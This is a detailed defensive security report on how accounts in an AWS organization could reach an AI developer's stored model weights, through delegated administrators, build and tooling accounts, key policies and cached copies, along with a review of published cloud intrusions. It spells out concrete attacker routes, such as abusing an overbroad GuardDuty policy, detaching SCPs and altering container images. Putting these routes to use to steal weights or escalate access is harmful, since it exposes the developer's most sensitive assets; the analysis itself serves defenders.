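AWS usually recommends delegation to companies that want fewer people in their management account. The management account authorizes a member account, which AWS calls a delegated administrator, to run a particular service across the organization. The team that looks after the service then works in that member account instead of the management account.

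Some delegated administrators can get into the weight account almost as easily as the management account can, while others can only read reports about it. AWS calls them all delegated administrators, so a reviewer has to check what each service does.

### How delegation works

Delegation takes two steps, both in the management account. The first is to turn on trusted access for the service. According to AWS, the service can then create a service-linked role, with permissions AWS defines, in any account where it needs one. The weight account's administrators can do little to prevent this, because their account already contains a role that lets AWS Organizations create these service-linked roles, and they can't delete that role once the organization has turned on all its features.

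The administrator then registers a member account to run the service. People in that account still need permission to use the service, but whoever administers the account can grant it.

AWS confirms that SCPs still apply to a delegated administrator, an advantage over the management account. For example, an SCP could allow only two roles in the account to use the service. But the SCP limits only what the account's own users can request, not what the service then does in the weight account through a service-linked role.

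### What every delegated administrator can see

According to NetSPI, a penetration testing company, someone in an ordinary member account can see that account and the management account's number, but not which other accounts exist. AWS lets a delegated administrator read the full list of accounts, the organizational units, and the organization's policies, including which accounts each policy applies to. It can also list the other delegated administrators and the services they manage.

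A delegated administrator account can see the organization's account names, service control policies (SCPs) and other delegated administrators, whichever service it runs. Suppose the developer registers an account to run a cost-saving tool. An intruder there could find the account that stores the weights by its name, read the SCPs that protect it, and identify the account that runs a more useful service. This would save the intruder a lot of guessing, though it wouldn't give access to the weights.

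### Services that give people access

AWS lists about forty services that support delegated administrators, but only a few of them can give someone access to the account that stores the weights. IAM Identity Center does this most directly. Employees sign in to it once and can then enter the accounts an administrator has assigned to them. To assign an account, the administrator chooses a user or group and a permission set, which is a reusable bundle of policies. Identity Center then creates a matching role in the account.

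In an organization NetSPI had built for testing, a tester who controlled the management account created a new user, gave that user full administrator permissions in a member account, and signed in there. AWS's rules allow a delegated administrator for Identity Center to do the same to any member account, including the one that stores the weights, without approval from anyone in that account.

According to AWS's *Register a member account*, this delegated administrator can't change permission sets used in the management account, turn user access to that account on or off, or appoint another delegated administrator. But it can edit group membership, so if a group has administrator access to the management account, the delegated administrator can add someone to that group. AWS's *Delegated administration* therefore advises companies to assign individual users rather than groups to the management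 account.

That advice helps less if the company keeps its user list in Identity Center itself, because an Identity Center administrator may be able to reset a user's password. *Out of Sight, Beneath the Surface* (Zamir, 2025), a study for the security company Cymulate, describes this as another way into the management account. AWS recommends restricting who can reset passwords and edit groups.

Many companies keep their user list in an outside directory, such as Okta, and copy it into Identity Center. The directory's regular updates then overwrite any changes the delegated administrator makes to groups, and AWS provides a sample SCP that stops that administrator from adding users to groups. But if the developer gives a group access to the weight account, a directory administrator could add someone to that group without ever signing in to AWS.

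The delegated administrator for IAM also belongs among the powerful accounts, since it can open the root sessions described earlier.

In August 2026, AWS added another service for granting access, account access manager, which lets a company assign its existing roles to people who sign in through Identity Center (AWS, 2026). Its delegated administrator can give people access to member accounts but can't turn access to the management account on or off, according to the service's *Delegated administration* page.

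AWS's *Prepare your IAM roles* says that a role's trust policy must admit the service before anyone can assign the role, so the weight account's administrators can keep WeightReader out of the service by leaving its trust policy unchanged. AWS recommends that customers add the service to new roles automatically where needed, but a company that did so for every role would lose this protection.

Choosing the newer service for the weight account doesn't protect it from Identity Center. AWS's *Account access manager* says that companies can use the two services side by side, so an Identity Center administrator could still create a new role in the weight account.

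### Services that deploy things

CloudFormation creates resources from a template, and its StackSets feature applies one template to many accounts, for example to set up the same logging in each. A template can also create roles, so an intruder who controls a delegated administrator for StackSets could create a role in the weight account and make that role trust an outside account. If the template gave the role full permissions, the intruder would be an administrator of the weight account.

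StackSets can deploy to every member account, but AWS's *Create CloudFormation StackSets with service-managed permissions* says that it never deploys to the management account. AWS's *Register a delegated administrator member account* warns that the management account can't restrict a delegated administrator to particular organizational units or operations. The person who deploys a template can exclude accounts, which helps the infrastructure team avoid deploying to the weight account by mistake but doesn't stop an intruder from including it.

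StackSets can also deploy automatically to accounts that join the organization later. A new weight account could therefore receive a role that nobody on the weights team asked for, as could happen with Control Tower.

An SCP on the weight account may reduce the risk. According to AWS, StackSets creates two roles in each target account, a service-linked role and an ordinary service role. Only the service-linked role is exempt from SCPs. An SCP that forbids creating or changing roles should therefore stop deployments that rely on the ordinary service role, though the developer would want to test this.

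Zamir points out that an intruder could add one small item to a StackSet that the company already uses everywhere, and that monitoring tools may ignore the change because the deployment looks routine. Turning off trusted access afterwards wouldn't remove the item, because AWS leaves in place everything that StackSets has already deployed.

Service Catalog, which offers employees approved templates, carries a similar but probably smaller risk. Zamir suggests that an intruder could alter a template so that it creates a hidden way in. Presumably someone in the weight account would have to use the altered template first.

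### Services that mainly report

Most of the services on AWS's list monitor accounts or help manage costs. For example, GuardDuty looks for signs of an attack, and S3 Storage Lens reports on how accounts use storage. An intruder who controls the delegated administrator account for one of these services mostly gains information.

A delegated administrator account that can only gather information about other accounts may still find a way into one that is misconfigured. In its test organization, NetSPI made one member account the delegated administrator for IAM Access Analyzer, which looks for roles and resources that outsiders can use. From that account, the tester found a role in another member account that any AWS account could assume. NetSPI had also run the search from the management account, where it then assumed the role and entered the other account. Access Analyzer revealed this opening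 but didn't create it, and would have found nothing similar in a weight account whose roles trust only specific principals inside the organization.

An intruder can also use some reporting services to hide. The delegated administrator for AWS's Inspector, which looks for software flaws, can turn off scans in member accounts and suppress findings.

A few services are harder to classify. The delegated administrator for AWS Backup can set backup plans for the whole organization, and a backup of the weights is another copy to protect. AWS Account Management lets a company edit its accounts' contact details from one place. NetSPI suggests that an intruder could change those details to make a later attempt to deceive the company's engineers more convincing, though it had not tested this.

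| Service | What its delegated administrator can do in the weight account | Reach into the management account | Number allowed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM Identity Center | Make someone an administrator | None directly, but possible through groups or passwords | One |
| Account access manager | Give someone a role that already trusts the service | None directly, but the caution about groups applies | One |
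| CloudFormation StackSets | Create roles and other resources | None, because it never deploys there | Up to five |
| CloudTrail | Log activity | Can log activity there too | Several |

### Delegated control of organization policies

A company can also delegate control of its organization policies. AWS (2022) introduced this for SCPs and three other policy types. The company writes a policy in its management account that names a member account and lists what that account can do, such as create or attach SCPs. Zamir notes that the company can limit this to one organizational unit. The research unit's administrators could then manage only that unit's SCPs. Wiz's *Use cases for Delegated Administrator for AWS Organizations* adds that a company can't delegate these powers to an account in another organization.

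Someone who controls SCPs can remove protections, although that control alone doesn't let them read the weights. NetSPI's *Pivoting Clouds in AWS Organizations* describes a test in which an SCP barred a member account from using S3, but the management account had given that account the right to detach policies. The tester used this right to detach the SCP and could then use S3. SCPs therefore do little to restrict a delegated administrator account that can detach the ones applied to it.

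An intruder who controlled both the delegated administrator for IAM and an account that can detach the weight account's SCPs could remove a block on root sessions in the weight account and then open a root session there. A company that delegates control of SCPs should probably exclude the ones that protect the weights. The management account can limit the delegation of SCPs in this way, but it can't do the same for StackSets.

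### What did the Cymulate study find?

AWS writes some permission policies, called managed policies, for its customers. One of these, AmazonGuardDutyFullAccess, was for people who run GuardDuty, but Zamir found that version 1 allowed far more than running GuardDuty requires.

The policy included permission to register a delegated administrator, which a GuardDuty team might reasonably need, but didn't limit that permission to GuardDuty. Anyone in the management account with the policy could register any member account as the administrator for any service that supports delegation, including Identity Center.

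Zamir tested this in an organization with three active accounts. He assumed that an intruder had administrator access to an ordinary member account and had stolen the keys of a management-account user whose only policy was this one. The intruder used the keys to make the member account the delegated administrator for Identity Center. From that account, the intruder could add a user to a group with administrator access to the management account, and so take over the entire organization.

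AWS accepts the registration request only from the management account, so the intruder first had to control a user or role there that had the faulty policy. Control of a member account wasn't enough by itself, although Zamir writes in the summary that the flaw could allow a takeover "from a compromised member account". The attack also required that Identity Center had no delegated administrator yet, and the final step into the management account depended on the kind of group assignment that AWS advises against.

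The study is better read as showing how an intruder could turn a minor identity in the management account into full control, which is still serious. Zamir notes that companies may create GuardDuty identities for outside monitoring systems, which usually need keys that could leak. He also says that running GuardDuty from the management account goes against recommended practice, which probably limited how many companies were exposed. AWS's statement describes "a very limited set of circumstances" and gives no number.

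AWS released a replacement, AmazonGuardDutyFullAccess_v2, which lets its holder delegate administration of GuardDuty only. It notified the affected customers and, from August 26, 2025, stopped anyone from attaching the old policy to a user or role. It left existing attachments in place in case customers' systems relied on them. A developer whose organization existed before that date should check whether anyone in the management account still has the old policy.

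A company that writes its own policies could make the same mistake. The sample policy in AWS's *Security in account access manager* avoids it with a condition that lets anyone with the policy register delegated administrators only for that service.

### Should a company assign sensitive services in advance?

Zamir recommends delegating administration of Identity Center and StackSets to locked-down accounts even if the company doesn't plan to use these services. He reasons that each service can have only one delegated administrator, so an intruder in the management account would find that role already assigned.

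A company can register one locked-down account to keep other accounts from becoming delegated administrators, but only if the service allows just one. According to AWS's documentation, Identity Center allows one and StackSets allows up to five, so four more accounts could still be registered for StackSets. The company could register five locked-down accounts, but all five could then deploy to the account that stores the weights. CloudTrail also allows several delegated administrators, according to a training exercise by the security research company Securosis.

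Even for Identity Center, the advice stops only some intruders. The version 1 policy let its holder register a delegated administrator. If the company had already registered a locked-down account, an intruder with only that permission could not register another. An intruder who could also remove delegated administrators could deregister the locked-down account and then register a different one.

The advice also has a drawback when the company doesn't use the service. AWS tells customers to turn on trusted access before registering an account, so the company would have to let an unused service work across its organization. For StackSets, it seems safer to leave trusted access off, since delegated administrators can't deploy to the organization's accounts without it. NetSPI likewise recommends turning on these features only where the company needs them.

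### Is delegation worth the extra accounts?

AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*, part of its security reference design, treats delegation as a best practice. That seems right for the organization as a whole, because without delegation the people who run these services have to work in the management account, where a careless permission does the most damage. Zamir's study supports this, since a company that ran GuardDuty from a member account would not have needed the faulty policy in its management account.

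Delegating Identity Center does less to protect the weights. The weight account is a member account, so an intruder who controls Identity Center can become its administrator whether Identity Center is run from the management account or a delegated one. Delegation adds another account that can reach the weights, and the management account still can. In return, fewer people need to enter the management account, and SCPs apply to those who now work in the delegated account instead.

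The number of added accounts depends on where the developer puts each service. If one member account runs Identity Center and another runs StackSets, an intruder can reach the weights through whichever is easier to break into. Putting both services in one account that very few people can enter leaves one fewer account to defend, but its administrators then control both services.

Reporting services are better kept in a different account from Identity Center, because many more people use them. Securosis's exercise runs Identity Center in one account and CloudTrail in a separate audit account. A company in a hurry might instead register a single "security account" for everything, since AWS's reference design lists Identity Center with GuardDuty and Macie among the security services that support delegation. An analyst who became an administrator of that account to adjust GuardDuty's alerts could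 also give herself access to the weights.

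## How do build and tooling accounts come to reach the weights?

The tooling account, which holds the Deployer role, can be an ordinary member account with no authority over the organization. It can still provide a path to the weights if a role in the weight account trusts it, if it controls software that runs in a reader account, or if it controls an encryption key, an access policy or a second copy of the weights.

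### Why companies use a central build account

Large companies usually have a build system that tests each change, packages the software and installs it on live servers. Many run this system in its own account, which AWS's *Advanced OUs* recommends for several reasons. The build system controls what reaches customers, so a company may want different rules for it than for its live servers. It also needs tools that live servers don't, and leaving those tools off the servers gives an intruder less to attack. One build system often installs software in both test and live accounts, so running it in a live account would give that account access to the test accounts.

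To install anything in another account, the build system needs an identity there. This is usually a role that has the same name in every account and trusts the central account. Security scanners often work this way too. When the company opens a new account, it adds the role so that the central tools can operate there.

A scanner's role can usually only read, but a build role can usually create, change and delete almost anything, because the central team can't predict what each application will need.

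AWS suggests a separate build account for each application, so that teams depend less on a shared system run by a central team. Separate accounts also limit the damage from a break-in, because an intruder in the build account for the company's website would have no role to assume in the weight account.

### Through a role in the weight account

AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a toolkit for defining cloud resources in ordinary programming languages, shows how much power a build role can have. Before engineers can use it to deploy to an account, someone has to prepare, or "bootstrap", the account. According to AWS, this creates five roles there, including a deployment role and an execution role. A build job in another account assumes the deployment role and gives CloudFormation a template. CloudFormation then uses the execution role's permissions to create the resources.

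Whoever bootstraps an account lists the other accounts that may deploy to it. The execution role is a full administrator by default, and AWS's *cdk bootstrap* displays a warning that every account on the list effectively gets that role's permissions. If the weight account's list includes the tooling account, a build job in the tooling account can do anything in the weight account. The list contains account numbers, not roles, so administrators of the tooling account choose who can use this access.

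AWS says on its support site that the default "goes against the least privilege principle" and explains how to substitute a narrower policy. Restricting only the deployment role would do little. In an early version of CDK, AWS removed that role's permission to directly read buckets in the account, but noted that the role was "effectively an administrator" and could still use CloudFormation to make a bucket readable.

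There is usually a good reason to trust the tooling account. AWS describes the list of trusted accounts as useful when a pipeline in one environment deploys into another, and somebody has to set up the weights bucket, its logging and its alarms. But a weight account has few resources that rarely change, so its administrators could probably do this work themselves.

CDK also lets an administrator trust an account only to look things up. According to AWS, the role used for these lookups has full read-only permissions in the bootstrapped account. The weight account's administrators should check whether that role can decrypt the weights before they trust another account to use the role.

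Some build tools use role chaining. Trifork's *AWS Account Factory for Terraform* describes one such tool, which AWS provides for creating and configuring accounts from code. Each build job assumes a central role called AWSAFTAdmin, which then assumes another role in the account the tool is configuring. AWSAFTAdmin's trust policy covers its whole account, so anyone there with permission to assume it can follow the same chain. AWS calls this account the tool's "management account", but it isn't the organization's management account.

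An intruder on a build machine can use that machine's role, as on any virtual machine. *Detect cross-account access risks in AWS with Datadog* (Mooney) describes how this can lead to a more powerful role in another account. Build machines are a likely target because they run code from many engineers and often install packages from outside the company. AI coding agents can also hold credentials in these accounts. AWS now offers a ready-made policy for identities that use its services through MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools.

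### When only the reader account trusts the tooling account

The developer could bootstrap the reader account for CDK and not the weight account. This is much safer, but the deployment role in the reader account has an unusual permission to read files in other accounts' buckets and decrypt them through S3, if those buckets and keys allow it.

AWS explains that the role needs this permission to fetch packages the build system stored in another account. The permission covers every key because the key the role needs doesn't exist yet when someone bootstraps the account. AWS's security checks flag the policy, but AWS reviewed it and concluded it isn't a security problem, since each bucket or key must also grant access.

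AWS's reasoning holds if the weights' bucket and key policies name only ModelServer. If both policies name the whole reader account, the deployment role seems to meet every requirement. Anyone in the tooling account who can assume that role could then download the weights without changing any software. AWS also mentions a limit to keys in the same account, but the policy it publishes on the same page contains no such limit. A developer with policies this broad should therefore test what the role can read.

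### Through software that runs in a reader account

If the developer removes Deployer from ModelServer's trust policy and deletes the CDK roles from the reader account, no role in the reader account or the weight account will trust the tooling account. But the tooling account will still build the software that ModelServer runs.

The build system packages that software as a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and stores the image in a registry in the tooling account. When a server starts in the reader account, it downloads the image and runs the program as ModelServer. If an intruder in the tooling account adds an altered image and the servers download it, the intruder has the same access to the weights as the contractor who could change ModelServer's software.

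| Policy | Where it sits | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repository policy on the image | Tooling account | The reader account can download the image |
| ModelServer's trust policy | Reader account | The AWS service that runs the servers can assume the role |
| WeightReader's trust policy | Weight account | ModelServer can assume the role |

None of these policies gives the tooling account access to anything. The only policy that connects it to the reader account lets the reader account download from the tooling account. A reviewer who searched the other two accounts for roles that trust the tooling account would find none.

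AWS also recommends this arrangement, since build jobs need to write to the store of finished software, while live accounts should only need to read from it. This is good advice because it stops an intruder on one live server from altering the software that other servers will run, but anyone who can write to the store can still control the servers that run its software.

More accounts may be able to write to an image repository than the developer expects. A sample AWS policy for sharing a repository with a second account allows that whole account to upload images as well as download them. If the company copied that policy to share ModelServer's image with a development account, an intruder in that account might be able to replace the image.

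Other companies keep a registry in the reader account and copy images into it from the tooling account. AWS's *Granting registry permissions for cross account replication in Amazon ECR* says the receiving account must permit this in a registry policy. A reviewer could find the tooling account's number in that policy but would have to know to look there, because it is not a trust policy and mentions only images.

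CDK makes the images in its own repositories immutable, so nobody can overwrite an existing one. This helps when a server requests one exact version, but it helps less if the build system also sets which version the servers run, because an intruder could then add a new image and point the servers to it.

Templates carry the same risk as images. If the reader account creates its servers from a template stored in the tooling account, someone who can edit the template can change what the servers do when they start.

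People in the reader account may also be able to run their own code as ModelServer. For example, AWS has a ready-made policy for data scientists that lets them pass any role to SageMaker AI, its service for training and running models. If ModelServer's trust policy lets SageMaker assume the role, a data scientist with the ready-made policy could start a job that runs as ModelServer. The ready-made policy is meant to let data scientists run their own experiments, and whoever attached it may not have considered which roles the account contained.

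### Through keys, policies and copies

A central team may control something that protects the weights even if its everyday work never involves reading them.

| What the team controls | Permission involved | Legitimate reason | What an intruder would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Changing the key policy, or decrypting | One team manages encryption for the company | Access to the encrypted files |
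| Bucket policy | Replacing the policy | A tool repairs buckets that someone left open to the public | A way to decrypt the files |
| Backups | Restoring or copying a backup | The company can recover from deletion or ransomware | Permission to use the backup's key |
| Replicas | Choosing where S3 copies new files | Servers in another region can load the model faster | Permission to use the key for the replica |

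Some companies create all their encryption keys in one central account. That account's administrators can then change the key policy for the weights without entering the weight account. They still can't download the files unless the bucket policy also allows it, but the weight account now controls only one of the two permissions a reader needs.

A key policy may not list everyone who can use the key, because KMS also allows access through separate permissions called grants. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* says that a grant can be temporary and can go to someone in another account. When an administrator adds an outside account as a key user in the console, AWS by default lets that account create grants, but only through AWS services that work with KMS. Those services need grants to encrypt and decrypt customers' data. A reviewer should therefore check the key's grants as well as its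 policy.

KMS refuses some requests from outside accounts even when the key policy allows them. For example, an outside account can't schedule the deletion of a key, so an intruder there can't make the weights unreadable by deleting the key. This doesn't prevent theft.

AWS accepts a new bucket policy only from an identity in the account that owns the bucket, so a central tool that repairs bucket policies needs a role in the weight account. That role might have no permission to read files, so a reviewer who looked only for people who can read the weights could miss it. But whoever uses the role could give someone else access to the bucket and, if the role can also change key policies, let that person decrypt the weights.

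For the most isolated backups, AWS recommends that ideally no one have access to both the backups and the regular accounts. In AWS's example, a company puts two ordinary applications' backups in a shared account but gives a highly sensitive application its own backup accounts. Separate backup accounts seem right for weights too. AWS also recommends locking these backups for at least 14 days, which protects them from deletion but not from someone who is allowed to read them.

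### What security tools can read

A security tool may need only a list of what an account contains, or it may need to open the files. AWS has a ready-made policy for each case, and their names are easy to confuse. SecurityAudit lets a tool view configuration and logs, so in the weight account the tool could find the bucket and see who can use it. ReadOnlyAccess also lets a tool read the data in S3 buckets, so the tool could download the weights if it could also decrypt them. AWS has another policy, for view-only users, that gives broad read access but excludes stored data.

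Scanners may also copy disks. The security company Mondoo offers a scanner that runs in one central account and assumes a role in each account it checks. Unless the customer turns the feature off, the role can take snapshots of virtual machines' disks so that the scanner can check their operating systems. In a reader account, those disks may contain the weights.

Even a tool that reads only configuration can help an intruder. Token Security's *AWS Built a Security Tool. It Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) examines Account Assessment for AWS Organizations, an AWS tool that finds policies giving one account access to another. The tool uses a central role in a "hub" account to assume matching "spoke" roles in the accounts it checks.

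Token Security found the tool while investigating a customer's accounts. The production and management accounts each had a role that trusted two roles in the development account, where security was weaker. Someone who took over either development role could list the sensitive accounts' roles, policies, storage buckets, encryption keys and the names of their stored secrets, and could read the keys' policies.

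The customer had followed AWS's instructions, which said to put the hub in any member account but not the management account. The instructions didn't warn that the choice of member account mattered. Customers could still have chosen a well-protected one, so Token Security goes too far in arguing that the instructions forced them to use a less secure account. The role names were also predictable, so an intruder could easily check whether a company used the tool.

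Token Security reported the problem on December 12, 2024, and AWS published new instructions on January 28, 2025. AWS now tells customers to protect the hub account as carefully as the most sensitive account they plan to scan, and still advises against using the management account as the hub. The new instructions don't change where existing hubs are deployed, so Token Security recommends that customers who installed the tool before January 28 remove it, unless the hub is already in a highly secure account.

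Token Security suggests that this access could help an intruder take over a whole organization. The intruder would also need some other weakness, because the access reveals names and policies, not the contents of files. Token Security describes only one customer and doesn't say how many others were affected. At an AI developer, the policies on encryption keys might be the most useful to an intruder. From the policy on the weights' key, the intruder would learn that ModelServer can decrypt, and so which reader account to attack.

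Under AWS's new advice, a developer that scans its weight account with this tool has to protect the hub account equally well. If it can't, it could leave the weight account out of the scan and review that account's policies by hand.

### Copies outside the weight account

The weight account's policies protect only the files stored there. ModelServer receives the files decrypted. If a program in the reader account saves them to a disk or another bucket, the reader account's policies control the new copy. The weight account's log records ModelServer's reads but not what happens to the files afterwards.

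Training creates copies of the weights before the weight account receives any. A training job regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights so far, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. It typically writes them to fast storage near the training machines. The last checkpoint may be identical to the finished model. If the developer copies the finished weights into the weight account but leaves the checkpoints in the training account, an intruder can steal the same model from there.

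Other copies come from preparing the model for use. Engineers often convert weights into a format that suits particular chips, or store each number less precisely so the model needs less memory. A build job might do this and save the result in the tooling account. The converted file can work almost as well as the original, and it may be much smaller and therefore easier to steal.

Inference servers, which run the model for customers, may also cache the weights on their own disks or on a shared drive so that a replacement server can start quickly without downloading them again. Some teams put the weights inside the container image instead, so every registry that receives the image has a copy. An account with read-only access to those images can still take the weights.

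If the developer discovers an intruder in the reader account, it can remove ModelServer from the key policy. This stops further reads from the weight account but doesn't affect a cache that holds the weights unencrypted or under a different key. To list the accounts that can reach the weights, the developer therefore has to start with every place it stores a usable copy.

The developer can keep fewer copies by deleting old checkpoints and having conversion jobs save their results in the weight account. Caches are harder to move there because they are useful only when close to the servers. Even a server without a cache has to hold the weights in memory while it runs the model.

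## What have real intrusions shown about movement between accounts?

Most of the evidence so far has come from AWS's documentation and from researchers who tested their own organizations. In published accounts of real intrusions, attackers obtained a key with permissions over several accounts, chained roles and tried the default organization role. Very few of these reports show an attacker getting from one AWS account into another.

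### The European Commission, March 2026

In March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP added credential-stealing code to Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for scanning software for known flaws. The European Commission received a tampered version through its normal software updates, and on March 19 an attacker obtained one of its AWS keys. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that this key carried management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission. CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attacker got in through Trivy, because of the date, the attacker's interest in AWS credentials and the version of Trivy the Commission was running.

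On the same day, the attacker began searching for more secrets. They also explored the environment and added a second key to an existing user, which draws less attention than creating a new user. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on March 24, five days after the theft, and the Commission shut off the keys the next day. The attacker had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data, which the extortion group ShinyHunters published on March 28. Nobody has established whether TeamPCP gave ShinyHunters its access or whether ShinyHunters only did the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

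CERT-EU wrote that the key could have let the attacker move to the Commission's other accounts, but that "no indication of such movement has been uncovered so far". CERT-EU didn't explain what the key's management rights were. The key could have come from the organization's management account, or belonged to a user who could assume roles in other accounts. The breach is good evidence that a scanner can expose a key with power over many accounts, but not that anyone used that power.

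The attacker may not have needed to use it. The compromised account helped run the hosting service for the europa.eu websites, and the stolen data related to as many as 71 of the service's clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. If each client had had its own account, the attacker would have needed extra steps to reach them all, though this key might have made those steps easy.

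A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. At two bytes each, about 46 billion of them would fit in a 91.7 GB file. The Commission's alerts included a warning of an unusually large volume of network traffic, but CERT-EU doesn't say how much data had already left by then.

### An intruder with six roles

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on November 28, 2025. The victim had left a user's credentials in publicly readable storage buckets, next to data for its AI models. The user had ReadOnlyAccess, a broad policy that some security scanners also receive, so the attacker could look through much of the account.

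The attacker failed to assume roles with names like "admin" but succeeded with three others. They gained full control by changing the code of a small program that AWS Lambda ran with an administrator's permissions. The user whose credentials they had stolen was allowed to edit that code, and the attacker made the program issue a key for an existing administrator. The contractor who could change ModelServer's software could use a similar method. The altered program ran eight minutes after the attacker took the first credentials, and three minutes later the attacker created a new administrator user. They lost access after just under two hours.

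Sysdig counted 19 principals in the attack, made up of 14 role sessions and five users. The 14 sessions came from only six roles, so the attacker controlled 11 distinct identities. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* reported the figure as "19 unique AWS accounts", a far more alarming claim that Sysdig never made.

In some cases the attacker assumed a role only to assume another from it, so role chaining does occur in real attacks. Brucato and Clark say that spreading the work over many identities made the attacker harder to track, and that any one of those identities would have been enough to keep access. But they don't say which accounts the six roles were in, so the attacker may never have left the account where they started. One role was named "management", which doesn't mean it belonged to the management account.

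The attacker certainly tried to reach other accounts. The compromised account was a member of an organization, and the attacker seems to have collected the organization's account numbers and tried the default organization role in every account. This failed in the management account because AWS creates the role only in member accounts. The role doesn't normally trust other member accounts either, and none of the 14 successful sessions used it. The attacker also tried three account numbers from outside the organization. Two of these were the digits in ascending and descending order, and Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model made them up.

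So at least one attacker knew the default role by name and tried it everywhere. These attempts are weak evidence of how dangerous the role is, because it becomes dangerous once someone controls the management account, and this attacker didn't.

The attacker also read the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, the service NetSPI's tester had used to find a role that any AWS account could assume. Brucato and Clark don't report that the attacker found a similar opening.

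### Attackers who did cross

The clearest example of movement between accounts is in AWS's incident response guide for CloudTrail investigations, which describes what AWS calls real-world scenarios. Working from an account that the victim trusted, an attacker used a role named CrossAccountS3Access to reach a storage bucket in another account. The attacker named the session after a migration script, but the company had not approved any such migration.

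The published log entries, dated January 2025, cover less than 15 minutes. The attacker listed the bucket's files within seconds of the first request. About three minutes later, they copied a financial report and a database of customers' personal details. Eleven minutes after that, they deleted both files and a backup of the production database.

The storage service's access log shows the two copies, but AWS says CloudTrail recorded nothing the session did between the listing and the deletions. An investigator who read only CloudTrail could have taken the incident for vandalism and missed the theft. Someone stealing weights would have no reason to delete anything, and might leave no alarming entry in CloudTrail.

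This case supports the basic concern about a weight account's exceptions. If one account lets another use its storage, an attacker in the second account can take the data. The case provides little other evidence. AWS has clearly edited the material, since account numbers are replaced with placeholders and the published logs give the same session two different names. The guide leaves open how the attacker gained access to the role. The trusted account could have been a build account or almost any other kind.

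AWS has also seen attackers spread outward from a management account. AWS's *Unauthorized tactic spotlight*, which appears to date from 2024, describes attackers who controlled a company's external sign-in system and used it to enter the company's AWS accounts. In the management account, they turned on IAM Identity Center, created a user and a set of permissions, and used these to give the user access to one member account after another. NetSPI's tester took much the same route. In some accounts, the attackers also reduced logging. The post describes a pattern AWS's responders had observed, not one intrusion from start to finish, so it doesn't cover what the attackers did once they had access to the member accounts.

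Datadog's *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes a more recent attacker who followed part of the same route. Using a leaked permanent key for a user in a management account, the attacker created an Identity Center user called "Secret", gave it permissions through a group, changed the settings to allow sign-in without MFA, and signed in as that user. Datadog doesn't report that the attacker entered any member account. The attacker also turned off trusted access for several services, including Access Analyzer and StackSets, even though StackSets was a possible route into the other accounts. Datadog couldn't work out why the attacker did this.

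Attackers may also have used the root sessions described earlier. The June 2026 update to AWS's catalog of attack techniques covers trust across an organization, and AWS presents it as based on patterns its responders had observed. In the catalog's entry on root sessions, AWS warns that an attacker could use one to turn off the root user's MFA or remove its password, which would lock out the account's rightful owners. Another page, *Lateral Movement*, lists the default organization role among the ways into a member account. AWS doesn't say on either page how many times it has seen these techniques, and both pages mostly describe what attackers "may" or "can" do.

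### Attacks that began in build systems

The Hacker News (2026), quoting Google's report, says an attack by a group Google tracks as UNC6426 began with a tampered release of nx, a software package, in 2025. The attackers stole a developer's token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The victim's AWS environment trusted GitHub through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service accept identities vouched for by another. Companies often set up this kind of trust so that build jobs don't need a permanent AWS key. The attackers used it to create a new administrator role, then copied files out of the victim's storage and destroyed data in its live systems. Google Cloud says they got full administrator permissions in less than 72 hours.

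This intrusion supports the earlier warning about build systems and shows that removing permanent keys doesn't remove the trust behind them. However, the attacker moved from GitHub into AWS, and Google's summary doesn't describe any movement between AWS accounts. This could be worse for an account that stores weights. If it had a role that trusted GitHub in the same way, an attacker could enter it without passing through any other AWS account, and a reviewer who looked only for trusted account numbers would miss the path.

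The tampered Trivy releases seem to have affected Cisco too. SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises Cisco source code* relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, based on an unnamed source. Attackers reportedly broke into Cisco's build and development environment and used stolen AWS keys to enter a limited number of its AWS accounts. Summarizing the same report, SANS Internet Storm Center says that the attackers copied more than 300 private code repositories, including some for AI products, and that several groups were involved.

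If the report is right, Cisco's case comes closest to showing the danger of a tooling account, because the attackers moved from the build environment into several cloud accounts. But they had more than one key, and each may have given access to only one account, in which case trust between accounts played no part. Even a developer that limited this trust perfectly could lose control of all its accounts this way if its build system held a separate key to each.

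Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* covers several victims of the same campaign. Wiz's responders saw attackers testing stolen keys within hours of the first tampered release and exploring AWS environments as little as a day after the theft. The attackers then ran commands inside live containers and took data from storage buckets, databases and password stores. Wiz reports movement through code repositories and containers but none between AWS accounts.

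The container technique would still worry a developer with a reader account, because it would let an attacker act as ModelServer.

### Why confirmed crossings are hard to find

Investigators can report only movement that left a record, and any one account's log records only part of a role chain. Some attackers deliberately make the record less complete. AWS's *CIRT insights* describes attackers who take over a member account and then remove it from its organization. The organization's central log and the central team that monitors GuardDuty alerts then stop receiving events from that account, so the request to leave may be among the last events the company sees from it.

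CERT-EU's finding about the Commission therefore depends on which logs the investigators had, and its report doesn't list them. The finding also came while analysts were still going through the stolen databases. The finding is probably right, since the Commission had a response team working on the case within a day of the first alerts, but "no indication" doesn't prove that nothing happened.

The published cases are also a selected sample. The Commission had a legal duty to notify CERT-EU, and ShinyHunters had put the data online, so that breach was unlikely to stay secret. Security companies write about attacks that they or their customers detected, and their reports often end with a list of products that would help. AWS adds new techniques to its catalog as its responders come across them, and calls the catalog "a continual work-in-progress".

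Incident reports probably overrepresent careless attackers. Wiz says that TeamPCP made no effort to blend in and gave resources names like "massive-exfil", and the attacker in Sysdig's case called some sessions "pwned". A patient attacker who used a trusted role at its usual hours, under its usual session name, would be much harder to notice and so less likely to appear in a report.

The small number of confirmed crossings is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers move between accounts. The attacker in the AWS guide crossed easily. The Commission's attacker found plenty to steal without crossing, which may be common. Settling the question would require knowing what share of intruders with a usable path to another account took it, and nobody has published that figure.

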